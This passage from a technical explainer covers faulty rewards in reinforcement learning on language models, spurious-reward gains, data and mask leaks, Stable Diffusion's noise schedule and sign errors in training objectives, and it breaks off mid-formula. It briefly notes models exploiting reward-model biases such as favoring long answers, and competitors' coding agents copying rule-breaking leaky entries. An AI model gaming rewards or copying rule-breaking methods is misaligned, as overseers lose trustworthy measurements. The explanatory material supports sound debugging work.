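A reward can be wrong because the stored answer is wrong or because the checker compares answers incorrectly. For example, a checker that doesn't recognize 0.5 and 1/2 as equal gives no reward for 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2.

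A wrong stored answer has a different effect here than in a classifier. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label influences training only if the model can produce a matching answer. Suppose the correct result is 12 but the stored answer is 17. If none of the model's 16 answers is 17, all get a reward of 0, none is above average, and the problem has no effect on the weights. But if the model often answers 17 by mistake, training reinforces that mistake.

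Errors in the comparison are easier to analyze. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and a fault flips each one with probability p. The average reward is then 1 − p for a right answer and p for a wrong one, a difference of 1 − 2p. At p = 0.4 the difference is 0.2, so the average update points in the right direction but is a fifth of the right length. At p = 0.5 the average update is zero. Above that, training favors wrong answers, as it would if a bug reversed the sign of every reward.

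A real checker usually rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones at different rates. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues model such checkers to find when noise only slows learning and when it makes learning go backwards. In a single step, if the checker rewards right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, right answers have a lead of a − b. A checker that rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one gives a lead of 0.5, so it still trains in the right direction.

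Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, randomly flipped rewards while training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, on 57,000 mathematics problems. They flipped all the rewards for a problem together, so every right answer to an affected problem counted as wrong and every wrong answer as right. The best accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems, was 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% with 40% of rewards flipped. Training collapsed when 50% were flipped. These results are close to what averaging predicts.

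A large part of this rise probably came from learning to present answers in the format the checker required. The model scored only 5% before training, but the same model started at 41.6% in the experiments described below. Lv and colleagues also replaced the checker with a program that rewarded phrases such as "First I need to", regardless of the final answer. The score still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of room for an answer.

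They concluded that the model had learned to reason during pretraining and that the rewards mainly brought out this ability. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that is weaker at mathematics, did poorly when trained with flipped rewards.

For open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues used reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. Training with a reward model that was 75% accurate worked about as well as with one that was 85% accurate, but results dropped clearly at 65%, even though that error rate of 35% is lower than the 40% of flipped rewards that did little damage in mathematics. A likely reason is that a reward model's errors have a pattern. If it overrates long answers, the model being trained can learn to write long answers, just as the arrow classifier learned to give the wrong direction for curved arrows.

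Even a checker that works perfectly can give misleading rewards. On a multiple-choice question with two options, a random guess earns the reward half the time. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-7B on two-option questions and tested it on questions with ten options. The model scored 47.0% when the wrong option in training was tempting and 39.9% when it was easy to dismiss. When the wrong option is easy to dismiss, flawed reasoning earns the reward almost as often as sound reasoning does, so the lead a − b is small.

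### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn from a reward that depends on a coin toss, though by the same arithmetic it should learn nothing. They trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with each of five rewards, keeping everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
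|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, from 64 tries before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and used that answer as the label. As in Wallace's experiment, the labels were a model's mistakes. They suggest that many of these labels were close to the correct answers and so rewarded largely correct reasoning. They also suggest that such a label partly works like the box reward, since an answer has to be complete and readable to match it.

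The pattern did not carry over to other model families. OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. The Llama models barely changed or got worse with spurious rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models showed clear gains with every reward except the coin toss.

The improvement from coin-toss rewards needs the most explanation. Most of the rewarded answers were right, but so were most of the unrewarded ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it makes the rewarded answers more likely and the unrewarded ones less likely, and these effects should cancel. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the score rose anyway, and these partly conflict.

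### Habits of the starting model

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing a short Python program and then predicting its output, although it cannot run the program. Shao and colleagues found this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500 before training. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code.

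Two interventions suggest that the habit causes part of the gain. When the team made the model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training. When they combined the box reward with a ban on Python, the gain disappeared.

But the habit can't explain the whole gain. If every answer had used code and code had stayed 60.9% accurate, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from the coin-toss reward. The wrong-answer reward also produced the same gain on MATH-500 when the team banned Python. Shao and colleagues treat code as one of several examples and mention less repetition as another.

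The useful habit also differs between models. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, wrote code in 92% of its answers but did better without it, and nearly all of its improvement came from problems where it stopped writing code. OLMo2-7B never wrote code, so training had no such habit to strengthen or weaken. *Mirage or Method?* similarly concludes from other tasks that odd results with spurious rewards depend on whether the model can already solve the problems when given several tries.

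### Clipping in the training algorithm

The model's habit of writing Python explains what training amplified, but not why random rewards amplified it, since they don't favor Python. Something else must favor what the model already does, and Shao and colleagues pointed to GRPO's clipping step, which the earlier description of the algorithm left out.

GRPO uses each set of answers for several updates, so the ratio ρ between a token's current and original probability drifts away from 1. With clipping, each token's term in the objective is

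min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â)

The function clip replaces a ratio outside the stated range with the nearest endpoint. A rewarded token therefore contributes no gradient once its probability has grown by the factor 1 + ε, and a penalized token contributes none once its probability has shrunk by the factor 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.2, clipping stops further increases to a token's probability of 0.1 once it rises to 0.12, and further decreases once it falls to 0.08. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only limit decreases, at 0.72. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so on balance the likely token becomes even more likely.

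To test this, the team switched clipping off, once in the code and twice by making only one update per set of answers, which keeps ρ at 1. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain over 650 steps, though some runs improved and others got worse by chance. The original version of the paper by Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation.

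Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a simple choice problem that doesn't involve language. GRPO drifted toward options that were likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest method of this kind, did not. On reasoning tasks, random rewards left scores flat with simpler algorithms, as theory predicts. With PPO and GRPO, they could raise or lower scores considerably, so random rewards are not a reliable way to improve performance.

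Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains. They derive an upper bound on clipping's effect and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. Clipping does lower the model's entropy, meaning the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers. This may help or hurt, depending on which answers those are.

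Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do damage when they reinforce wrong answers, so strong models lose less and are more likely to improve overall. If a model gets 14 of 16 answers right, a coin toss can reward only two wrong answers. If it gets two right, a coin toss can reward 14 wrong ones. Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which earlier studies had not found in Llama.

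### Memorized test problems

MATH-500 was public long before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, so the model may have seen the problems and their solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
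| MATH-500: correct answer to the unfinished problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Newer problems: rest reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Newer problems: correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The newer problems come from a May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, released after Qwen2.5. A model that can complete half of the older problems word for word has very likely seen them before.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Only correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards, given only for wrong answers, quickly ruined its arithmetic. They concluded that spurious rewards help the model retrieve answers it has memorized.

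Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for this retrieval inside the network. As training with incorrect rewards continued, the model predicted the MATH-500 answers with increasing confidence, but its predictions for the full text, including the problems, got worse. In Llama and OLMo, predictions for both the answers and the full text got worse. The team traced the retrieval to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal values from the trained model into the original one. Strengthening or weakening certain units in this part of the network raised or lowered the score on memorized problems.

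This is good evidence that memorization contributes to the gains on MATH-500, but not that it accounts for all of them. Random rewards may have failed on the long arithmetic expressions for other reasons, since these differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. Yan and colleagues themselves saw a small improvement on the newer problems under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which they attribute to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

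### Starting scores that were too low

The measured gain from training also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when the original was tested properly. Better prompts, suitable text generation settings and more careful reading of the answers could have produced the same improvement without training.

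In the LessWrong discussion *incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent llm*, a commenter objected that a better test procedure might also raise the trained models' scores. Settling this would require testing both versions of each model in the same way, which the critics agreed would be ideal.

Other results support their suspicion for the Qwen models. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower when the program wraps each problem in the official chat format, which the base model had not learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from training brought the model back to its score without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the team behind the original study, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the same model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training on coin tosses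 did.

### Random rewards on new problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards sometimes help even on problems that a program has just generated, so memorized tests cannot fully explain the effect. They used two saved versions of OLMo2, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more selected and task-focused text. They had each version write answers to synthetic arithmetic word problems, gave the answers random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers with the same rewards. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

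| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining version | Pretraining version | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining version | Mid-training version | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training version | Pretraining version | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training version | Mid-training version | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

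The mid-training version gained more from exactly the same answers and rewards. Chen and colleagues' argument about wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain this, because both versions were trained on the same number of such answers. The difference must come from what the model being trained could already nearly do.

Random rewards can bring out an existing ability, but in this experiment they usually did not. The run that ended at 80% gained 66.5 points, but the other 15 runs in that row gained less than half a point on average.

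The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens, so that there was nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a slightly later version of the model improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction makes the model produce mathematical reasoning, which random updates can then strengthen.

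The explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The starting model supplies the ability, which may be a habit, a memorized solution or a format it does not yet use consistently. Clipping and chance determine whether random updates strengthen that ability. How much each factor contributes is still unknown and probably differs between models and tests.

### Labels that are really wrong

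Another explanation for the success of the wrong-answer reward is that some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) used GPT-5 Pro and human experts to check a dataset from earlier work in which every label was supposedly incorrect, and found that 16% of the labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the file listed only one. In other cases, the program that filtered out correct answers missed them because they were written in a different notation.

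When trained without the correct labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9% lower on average across five tests than when trained on clean data, and lower than when rewarded for format alone. It also did worse than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each problem. At a noise rate of 50%, five algorithms meant to improve on GRPO each lost more than 5% on at least one test.

This result need not contradict Lv and colleagues, whose model barely suffered from 40% flipped rewards, because the two kinds of noise differ. A random flip affects every answer to a problem in turn, and its effect cancels out over many problems. The wrong labels here came from a model's own likely mistakes, so they repeatedly reward the same kind of error.

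The faulty filter is also an example of a silent error. Researchers built it to ensure that every label was wrong, but it let correct ones through, and the strong results that followed looked like a discovery about reinforcement learning.

### Checking the reward code

If a bug had replaced the checker in Shao and colleagues' program with a random number generator, the score on MATH-500 would still have risen from 49% to 71%, and the developers would have had little reason to check the code for errors. Correct rewards would have added only another eight points, and nobody would have noticed the difference without a correct run to compare.

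A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the reward code works, at least for a model that already has most of the ability. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, inverted rewards quickly lowered the score on new problems, so a steady rise on new problems makes it less likely that the checker mostly rewards wrong answers, though it could still be wrong 40% of the time.

The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running spurious rewards as a control and testing on several model families. If the real rewards do no better than random ones, either the checker is broken or the test can't detect the difference. The difference is easier to see on new problems. Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards on a 2025 competition held after the models' training data ended, while on the 2024 competition correct rewards gained 15.3 points and random ones 10.2. Mao and colleagues'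 results show that a single control run isn't enough, because one lucky run in 16 can gain more than 60 points.

A quicker test needs no training. A developer can collect a few dozen answers, including some in unusual notation, decide by hand which are right, and run them all through the checker. The share of right answers it rewards is an estimate of a, and the share of wrong answers it rewards is an estimate of b. If the two are close, the reward code is faulty, whatever the training curve looks like.

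## Leaked answers and misaligned targets

Annotators' random labeling mistakes make training look worse than it is, because the network can't predict them, while a leak makes it look better. A leak is information about the answer that the network receives in training but won't have in use. If the arrow classifier receives each photograph's file name, which contains "left" or "right", the name is much easier to use than the pixels. The loss approaches zero, and the network may learn almost nothing about arrows.

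Training does not correct this. A network learns to exploit a leak because doing so lowers the loss, which is also why it learns to undo a scrambled input.

### Three alignments of input and target

Language models are prone to leaks because the text they read is also the text they predict. During training, the model receives a whole sequence and makes a prediction at every position at once. Raschka's *next token prediction* gives the correct arrangement. For tokens t₀ to t₄, the input is t₀ to t₃ and the targets are t₁ to t₄, so the target at each position is the next token. An off-by-one error changes the target, as the table shows for "the cat sat on the mat".

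| Target at each position | Target at "cat" | Lowest loss | Text the model writes after "the cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | cat | 0 | cat cat cat |
| Next token (correct) | sat | Set by how predictable the text is | sat on the mat |
| Token after next | on | Higher than the correct one | on mat |

When the target is the current token, the model only has to copy its input. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* lists this among its examples of silent errors. Hugging Face's Transformers library had a version of this error until 2022. Its language models normally shift the labels themselves, but seungeunrho reported in *Shifting labels for causal LM when using label smoother* that the shift was missing when a user turned on label smoothing. Label smoothing gives the right token a target probability of, say, 90% and spreads the rest over the whole vocabulary.

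Label smoothing also hides the most obvious sign of the error. With 10% smoothing and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that copies perfectly still has a loss of about 1.4, which is believable for a language model.

The opposite error occurred in the same library's code for JetMoE, another language model. The code shifted the outputs against the labels, then passed them to a loss function that shifted them again. The 2025 fix, transformers' *Fixed a bug calculating cross entropy loss in JetMoeForCausalLM*, describes the result as "next next token prediction".

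The loss still falls in this case, because the word after next is partly predictable. It stays higher than it should because the model has to guess without seeing the word in between. Suppose each word in a simple language has two equally likely successors. The lowest loss for the next word is ln 2, or 0.69. The word after that can have four equally likely candidates, which raises the lowest loss to ln 4, or 1.39. A developer without a correct run to compare could blame the higher loss on a weak model. The generated text shows the error more clearly, because the model writes "on" directly after "the cat" and then skips another word.

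An extra shift can also leak the answer. If the program moves the outputs one position too early, the output computed at "sat" takes the place of the one computed at "cat". Its target is then "sat", which the model had already read when it computed that output.

Other alignment errors barely affect the loss. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025) describes one that occurs when a program divides a long text between processors and each processor then shifts its own labels. If one processor holds tokens 1 to 4 and another holds tokens 5 to 8, token 5 is never a target, because the first processor doesn't have it. The loss omits one target at each boundary, which is hard to notice when each processor holds thousands of tokens. Shifting the labels before dividing the text fixes the error.

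### Later tokens that get past the mask

Even with the right targets, the model must not use later tokens to make its predictions. In a transformer, attention computes a score for every pair of positions and turns the scores into weights that determine how much each position draws on the others. A causal mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. In Raschka's *causal attention* example, the position of "cat" can use "the" and "cat" but not "sat". Without the mask, it could also use "sat", the word it is supposed to predict.

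A mask that is off by one does nearly as much damage as a missing mask, because it exposes the next token, which is the one the model should predict. A model that has learned to copy that token fails during generation, when it writes one token at a time and the next token doesn't exist yet.

Information can also leak past a correct mask. *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (2021) analyzes a model that merges each group of k tokens into one to save computing time. To keep later tokens from affecting earlier predictions, the program must shift the sequence by at least k − 1 positions before merging. With groups of four and a shift of two, the first group contains the first two tokens. The output at the first position then depends on the second token, which is the token the model is supposed to predict there.

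In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe three such faults, which they encountered while developing a language model that combines several kinds of layer. In the first, the code applied the output shift twice. In the second, a hand-written attention routine let each position read its neighbors on both sides. In the third, the code combined information from the whole sequence before subtracting one attention pattern from another. None caused an obvious anomaly in the training records.

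Their test for leaks needs no training. It runs the model on two texts that differ only in the last token and compares every layer's outputs at all earlier positions. In a correct model these outputs are identical, because nothing before the last token may depend on it. The leak begins at the first layer whose outputs differ. The team inserted 192 faults into eight public models, and the test found the right layer every time. Checking the mask settings found none of the faults, because all of them were outside the mask.

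The test then exposed an error in the Transformers code for two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Both process text in chunks and pass summaries of earlier chunks to later ones. The code added up these summaries along the wrong dimension of an array, so a chunk could receive information from text that came after it. When the team changed token 400 of a 512-token text, Zamba2's outputs changed from position 256 onward, where its second chunk begins. Replacing the faulty lines eliminated the changes before token 400.

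This does not show that either model was trained with a leak. The faulty code runs only where certain faster GPU routines are missing, and Kim and colleagues could not test those routines. But the leak may affect the results of anyone who uses the faulty code to measure these models' loss or train them further. The two models share the faulty lines, so they count as one mistake and provide little evidence of how common such errors are.

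The team nearly missed it because their first tests used texts of 48 tokens, shorter than one chunk, so nothing could cross a boundary. Three other models had passed only because they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for any input. The team noticed when the test also failed to find faults they had inserted on purpose.

Leaks of this kind occur wherever data is ordered in time. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) gives an example from programs that predict share prices. To look up the price 200 days before day t, a program reads entry t − 200 of a list. On day 50 that is entry −150, which Python counts from the end of the list, so the program reads a future price without raising an error. One can detect the mistake by deleting the later days and checking whether the earlier results change.

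### Partial leaks

A complete leak brings the loss close to zero, which should make a developer suspicious. A partial leak is harder to recognize. Suppose a language model would reach a loss of 3.0 without a leak, and a fault makes 10% of the targets visible. If the model learns to copy those and predicts the rest as well as before, its loss is

0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

This assumes the visible targets are about as hard to predict as the others. A drop of 0.3 looks like a good but believable improvement. It is nearly three times the difference Dong and colleagues measured when they froze the query and key weights. A developer who had just changed the architecture would probably attribute the drop to that change.

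The model's performance in use depends on where the leak was. If the visible targets were scattered at random, the model has learned to predict a token when the answer isn't visible, and its loss returns to about 3.0. If they were always in the same place, such as the start of each chunk, training didn't teach the model to predict those tokens, and its predictions there may be useless.

A leak can also partly reveal every target instead of fully revealing some of them. A leak of b bits per token can lower the best possible loss by at most b × ln 2, or about 0.69b. One bit per token could therefore lower it from 3.0 to 2.31.

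Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few experts per layer, leak hints in this way. In a design called expert choice, each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from a chunk of text. Whether it picks an early token depends on the scores of later ones, so the choice carries information about text the model has not reached yet. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) measures the leak as the smallest number of bits of advice that would let a program reproduce the choices while reading from left to right. For example, if an expert picks the higher-scoring of two tokens, one bit is enough to indicate whether the second will score higher.

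*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that the experts' choices in a model with nine such layers could carry more than 50 bits per token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 200,000 takes fewer than 18 bits, so the choices could carry the whole answer, although a model may learn to use only a small part of this capacity. In the experiments, a model with 2 billion weights showed an abnormal drop in loss when the experts chose from chunks of 512 tokens. The drop disappeared when the program shuffled the tokens first, separating them from their context.

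The loss did not drop this way with chunks of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, although later tokens could still influence the choice. Any remaining leak was too small to see in the loss curve.

### Why held-out data contains the same leak

Held-out data can't reveal a leak in the code, for the same reason it can't reveal swapped color channels. If the mask lets the model read the next token during training, it also does so during testing. Both losses fall together, which looks like good generalization.

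The file-name leak works the same way. The name of a held-out photograph, such as "right_0412.jpg", reveals its label just as a training photograph's does, so the classifier fails only when someone uses it on pictures with ordinary names. Memorized test problems, like those in MATH-500, differ because the answers were in the training data and the evaluation code may be correct.

A 2026 OpenAI competition shows how much a leak can improve a held-out score. Participants had to reach the lowest loss on a fixed set of web text with a very small model. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes an entry that adjusted a small set of extra numbers on each stretch of text and then measured the loss on the same stretch. It scored 0.74 bits per byte, where lower is better. When Maio allowed the adjustment to use only text that the program had already scored, the result was 1.18, slightly worse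 than the 1.16 the model achieved with no adjustment. The method was deliberate, and participants were openly debating whether the rules allowed it, but an accidental leak would improve a score in the same way.

Competition also helps leaks spread, since people keep whatever lowers the loss. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, some entries that broke the rules scored unusually well, and other participants' coding agents copied them and continued in the same direction. A research team that tries fifty changes and keeps the best runs the same risk if one of them contains a leak.

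### The noise schedule in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had a small leak of this kind in its training recipe. Up to version 2.1, it could hardly make very dark or very bright pictures, and even the prompt "Solid black color" failed. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traced this to the way training hides the picture with noise.

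A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the program takes a picture x₀, mixes it with random noise ε, and asks the network to work out what the noise was. The mixture at step t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at step 1,000. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works back from the last step to the first. At the last step, therefore, the mixture in training should also be pure noise. In Stable Diffusion it was

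0.068 · x₀ + 0.998 · ε

The average over the whole picture is still recognizable in this mixture, even though no single pixel is. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, in which each channel of a 512 × 512 image has 64 × 64 = 4,096 values. Averaging that many values shrinks the noise by a factor of 64, to about 0.016. If a channel's true average is 1, the picture contributes 0.068 to the mixture's average, more than four times the noise. The network can therefore estimate the true average from the mixture, and it learned to rely on that estimate.

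When the trained network generates a picture, it starts from pure noise, whose average is close to zero. The network has learned to associate that average with medium brightness, so it produces a picture of medium brightness whatever the prompt asks for. Many programs made this problem worse by starting from an earlier step. With ten steps, for example, they began at step 901, where the network was trained on mixtures that contain even more of the picture.

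Lin and colleagues changed four things:

- They rescaled the schedule so that the picture's share at the last step is exactly zero.
- They changed what the network predicts. When the input is pure noise, a network that has to predict the noise can simply copy its input, which is the same problem as a language model whose target is the current token. The new target is a mixture of noise and picture that becomes the picture alone at the last step.
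- They made generation start from the last step.
- They rescaled the calculation that strengthens the influence of the prompt, because it overexposed pictures under the new schedule.

After further training with these changes, the model could produce black and white backgrounds. Its FID, a standard quality score that compares a set of generated pictures with real ones, improved much less. The official model had an FID of 23.76, where lower is better. The same amount of further training gave 22.96 without the changes and 21.66 with them. Most photographs have medium brightness, so a score averaged over ordinary captions is not very sensitive to this flaw, although a single request for a black picture revealed it.

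Offset noise was an earlier workaround that left the cause of the problem in place. The program adds the same random amount to every pixel of a channel, so the average no longer reveals the picture's brightness and the network learns not to rely on it. Lin and colleagues object that this can produce pictures that are too bright or too dark. *One More Step* (2023) offers an add-on module instead, and notes that the rescaled schedule requires a new prediction target at every step.

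*Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes a commercial model that uses a simplified form of the correction. Its developers raised the strongest noise to 20,000 times the strength of the picture, compared with about 15 times in the original Stable Diffusion. They found that a ratio somewhere between 136 and 317 was enough to stop the model from relying on a leaked average in pictures of 832 × 1,216 pixels. This fits the averaging argument, because each channel of the compressed picture has 104 × 152 values at that size, and averaging them shrinks the noise by a factor of 126. The noise must therefore be at least about 126 times as strong as the picture to hide its average.

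### Leakage in published science

Scientists in many fields now train models to predict diseases, court decisions or wars, and report the accuracy on held-out data as a finding. A leak can make such a finding false. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 published papers across 17 fields. A running list by the same researchers, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers across 30 fields by its last update in May 2024.

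The list sorts the errors into three groups. In the first, the test data influences training, for instance because the program selected the most useful inputs using all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. In the second, the model receives an input it should not have, such as a stand-in for the answer. In the third, the test data doesn't represent the cases the paper makes claims about.

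Researchers can easily leak answers when they fill in missing values. They often estimate these values from the other entries in the dataset. If they do this before separating the test data, the estimates can carry information between the training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan found this error in research on predicting civil wars. They examined 12 papers and found leakage in four, all of which had reported that complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. After the corrections, the complex models were not substantially better. The errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

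These numbers do not measure the share of all papers with leakage, because reviewers tend to look where they expect problems. The proportion they found ranges from 18 of 122 papers in a review of neuroimaging to all 17 in one of satellite imaging. Most of the 30 fields are medical, which AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* attributes to greater efforts to find errors in medicine. The count also depends on the definition of leakage. The preprint of the survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), listed all 62 papers in a review of radiology as affected, while the later list counts 16 of them.

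Many of the models in these papers are not neural networks, but any method that fits data will use a leaked answer if that improves the fit.

### Signs of a leak

The clearest sign of a leak is a loss below what is possible without one. Nobody knows this limit exactly for ordinary text, although a small model that beats a much larger one on the same text should arouse suspicion. A developer can create data with a known limit. If the text consists of random digits, no model can predict the next one, and the lowest loss on new digits is ln 10, or 2.30. The 10% leak from the earlier example looked like a modest improvement on ordinary text, but here it could lower the loss to 2.07, which is clearly below the limit.

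*Kan Extension Transformers* (2026) uses a similar test, which shuffles the targets within each batch and trains the model briefly. Perplexity still fell toward 1, equivalent to zero loss, in versions of the model that could read later tokens, but stayed high in versions without a leak. The test requires either short training or new data because a large model can eventually memorize even random targets.

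An unusually fast fall in the loss is another sign of a leak, since copying is easier to learn than predicting, but it is visible only when the leak is large. A drop of 0.3 in the first few hundred steps is easy to overlook because a language model's loss falls steeply then anyway.

The leak doesn't change the initial loss, because an untrained network has not yet learned to use it. Checking the initial loss therefore can't catch a faulty mask, though it would have caught the transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b.

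A developer can also compute the loss on the same text twice, once in a single pass over the complete text and once giving the model one token at a time. Later tokens are absent in the second case, so a leak through the model makes the two losses differ. Rounding also causes small differences. In a related comparison, Kim and colleagues found that outputs differed by about 0.0002 in a correct model and by around 10 when they inserted faults.

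None of these tests finds a leak in the data itself, such as a file name, a missing value filled in using the test set, or an input recorded only after the outcome. The code passes such an input to the model as intended, and random digits would not contain it. To find the leak, someone has to check whether each input will be available when the model makes its prediction.

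## Errors in the objective itself

When the coded objective itself is wrong, lowering the coded loss is no longer what the developers want, and a network's ability to work around faults doesn't help them.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Training changes the weights only in response to the coded objective.
2. Compensation removes obstacles to a low coded loss.
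3. An error in the coded objective is not such an obstacle.

Training will not correct a wrong objective, and whatever lets a network compensate for other bugs also helps it optimize that objective.

Suppose the arrow classifier's program swaps two color channels and also swaps the labels "left" and "right". The first layer learns to undo the channel swap, just as it would with correct labels. But the network also learns the swapped labels, so it gives the wrong direction for nearly every arrow. Its loss still approaches zero, and its measured accuracy is close to 100% if the same code labels the held-out photographs.

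Developers' intentions can affect the weights only through the code and data they supply, or when they intervene from outside, such as by stopping a run after reading the outputs. Suppose two teams run this program with the same data and the same random numbers, but one team swapped the labels on purpose and the other by mistake. Every update is identical, so both teams end up with the same network.

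Taken literally, the first premise is too strong, because weight decay, rounding and GRPO's clipping step also move the weights. But none of these depends on what the developers intended, so they don't undermine the argument.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, because compensation, when it works, lowers the loss written in the code. Compensation can fail, as it did when SmolLM3's processors shared a random seed.

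The third premise needs qualifying because some wrong objectives are harder to minimize than the intended one. A language model trained to predict the token after next can't reach as low a loss as one trained correctly. But predicting the next token instead would raise its loss, because its predictions are scored against the token after next.

Training on a wrong objective can also improve the intended one for a while. By the descent condition, a small step against the coded loss's gradient lowers the intended loss as long as the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. Like the constant gradient error, a wrong objective moves the end point of training, because training follows the coded loss where the two losses conflict.

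### One sign error in two places

The effect of a mistake depends heavily on where it is, as the one-weight network shows. Suppose the network learns by reinforcement from a photograph of a right arrow with x = 2. It answers "right" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−2w)) and gets a reward of 1 for "right" and −1 for "left", so its expected reward is 2p − 1. At w = 0, the expected reward is 0 and its slope with respect to w is 1, so a correct program with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the expected reward by adding 0.1 to the weight.

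A sign error in the update subtracts 0.1 from the weight instead of adding it. A sign error in the reward gives −1 for "right" and 1 for "left", which reverses the slope, so the weight also moves to −0.1.

| Program | Reported reward after 1 step | Reported reward after 100 steps | Correct answers after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | 0.97 | 99% |
| Sign error in the update | −0.10 | −0.97 | 1% |
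| Sign error in the reward | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1% |

The two faulty programs produce exactly the same weights at every step and differ only in the reward they report. When the error is in the update, the reported reward falls from the first step, and anyone watching would stop the run. When the error is in the reward, the reported reward follows the same curve as in the correct program. In a realistic task, these two curves would differ somewhat, because bad answers may be easier or harder to learn than good ones, but both would rise.

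### The sign flip at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI made this mistake in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights in the version they used, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. Labelers chose the best of four continuations. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each continuation a score s. The program then trained the language model to maximize

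R = s − β log(π/ρ)

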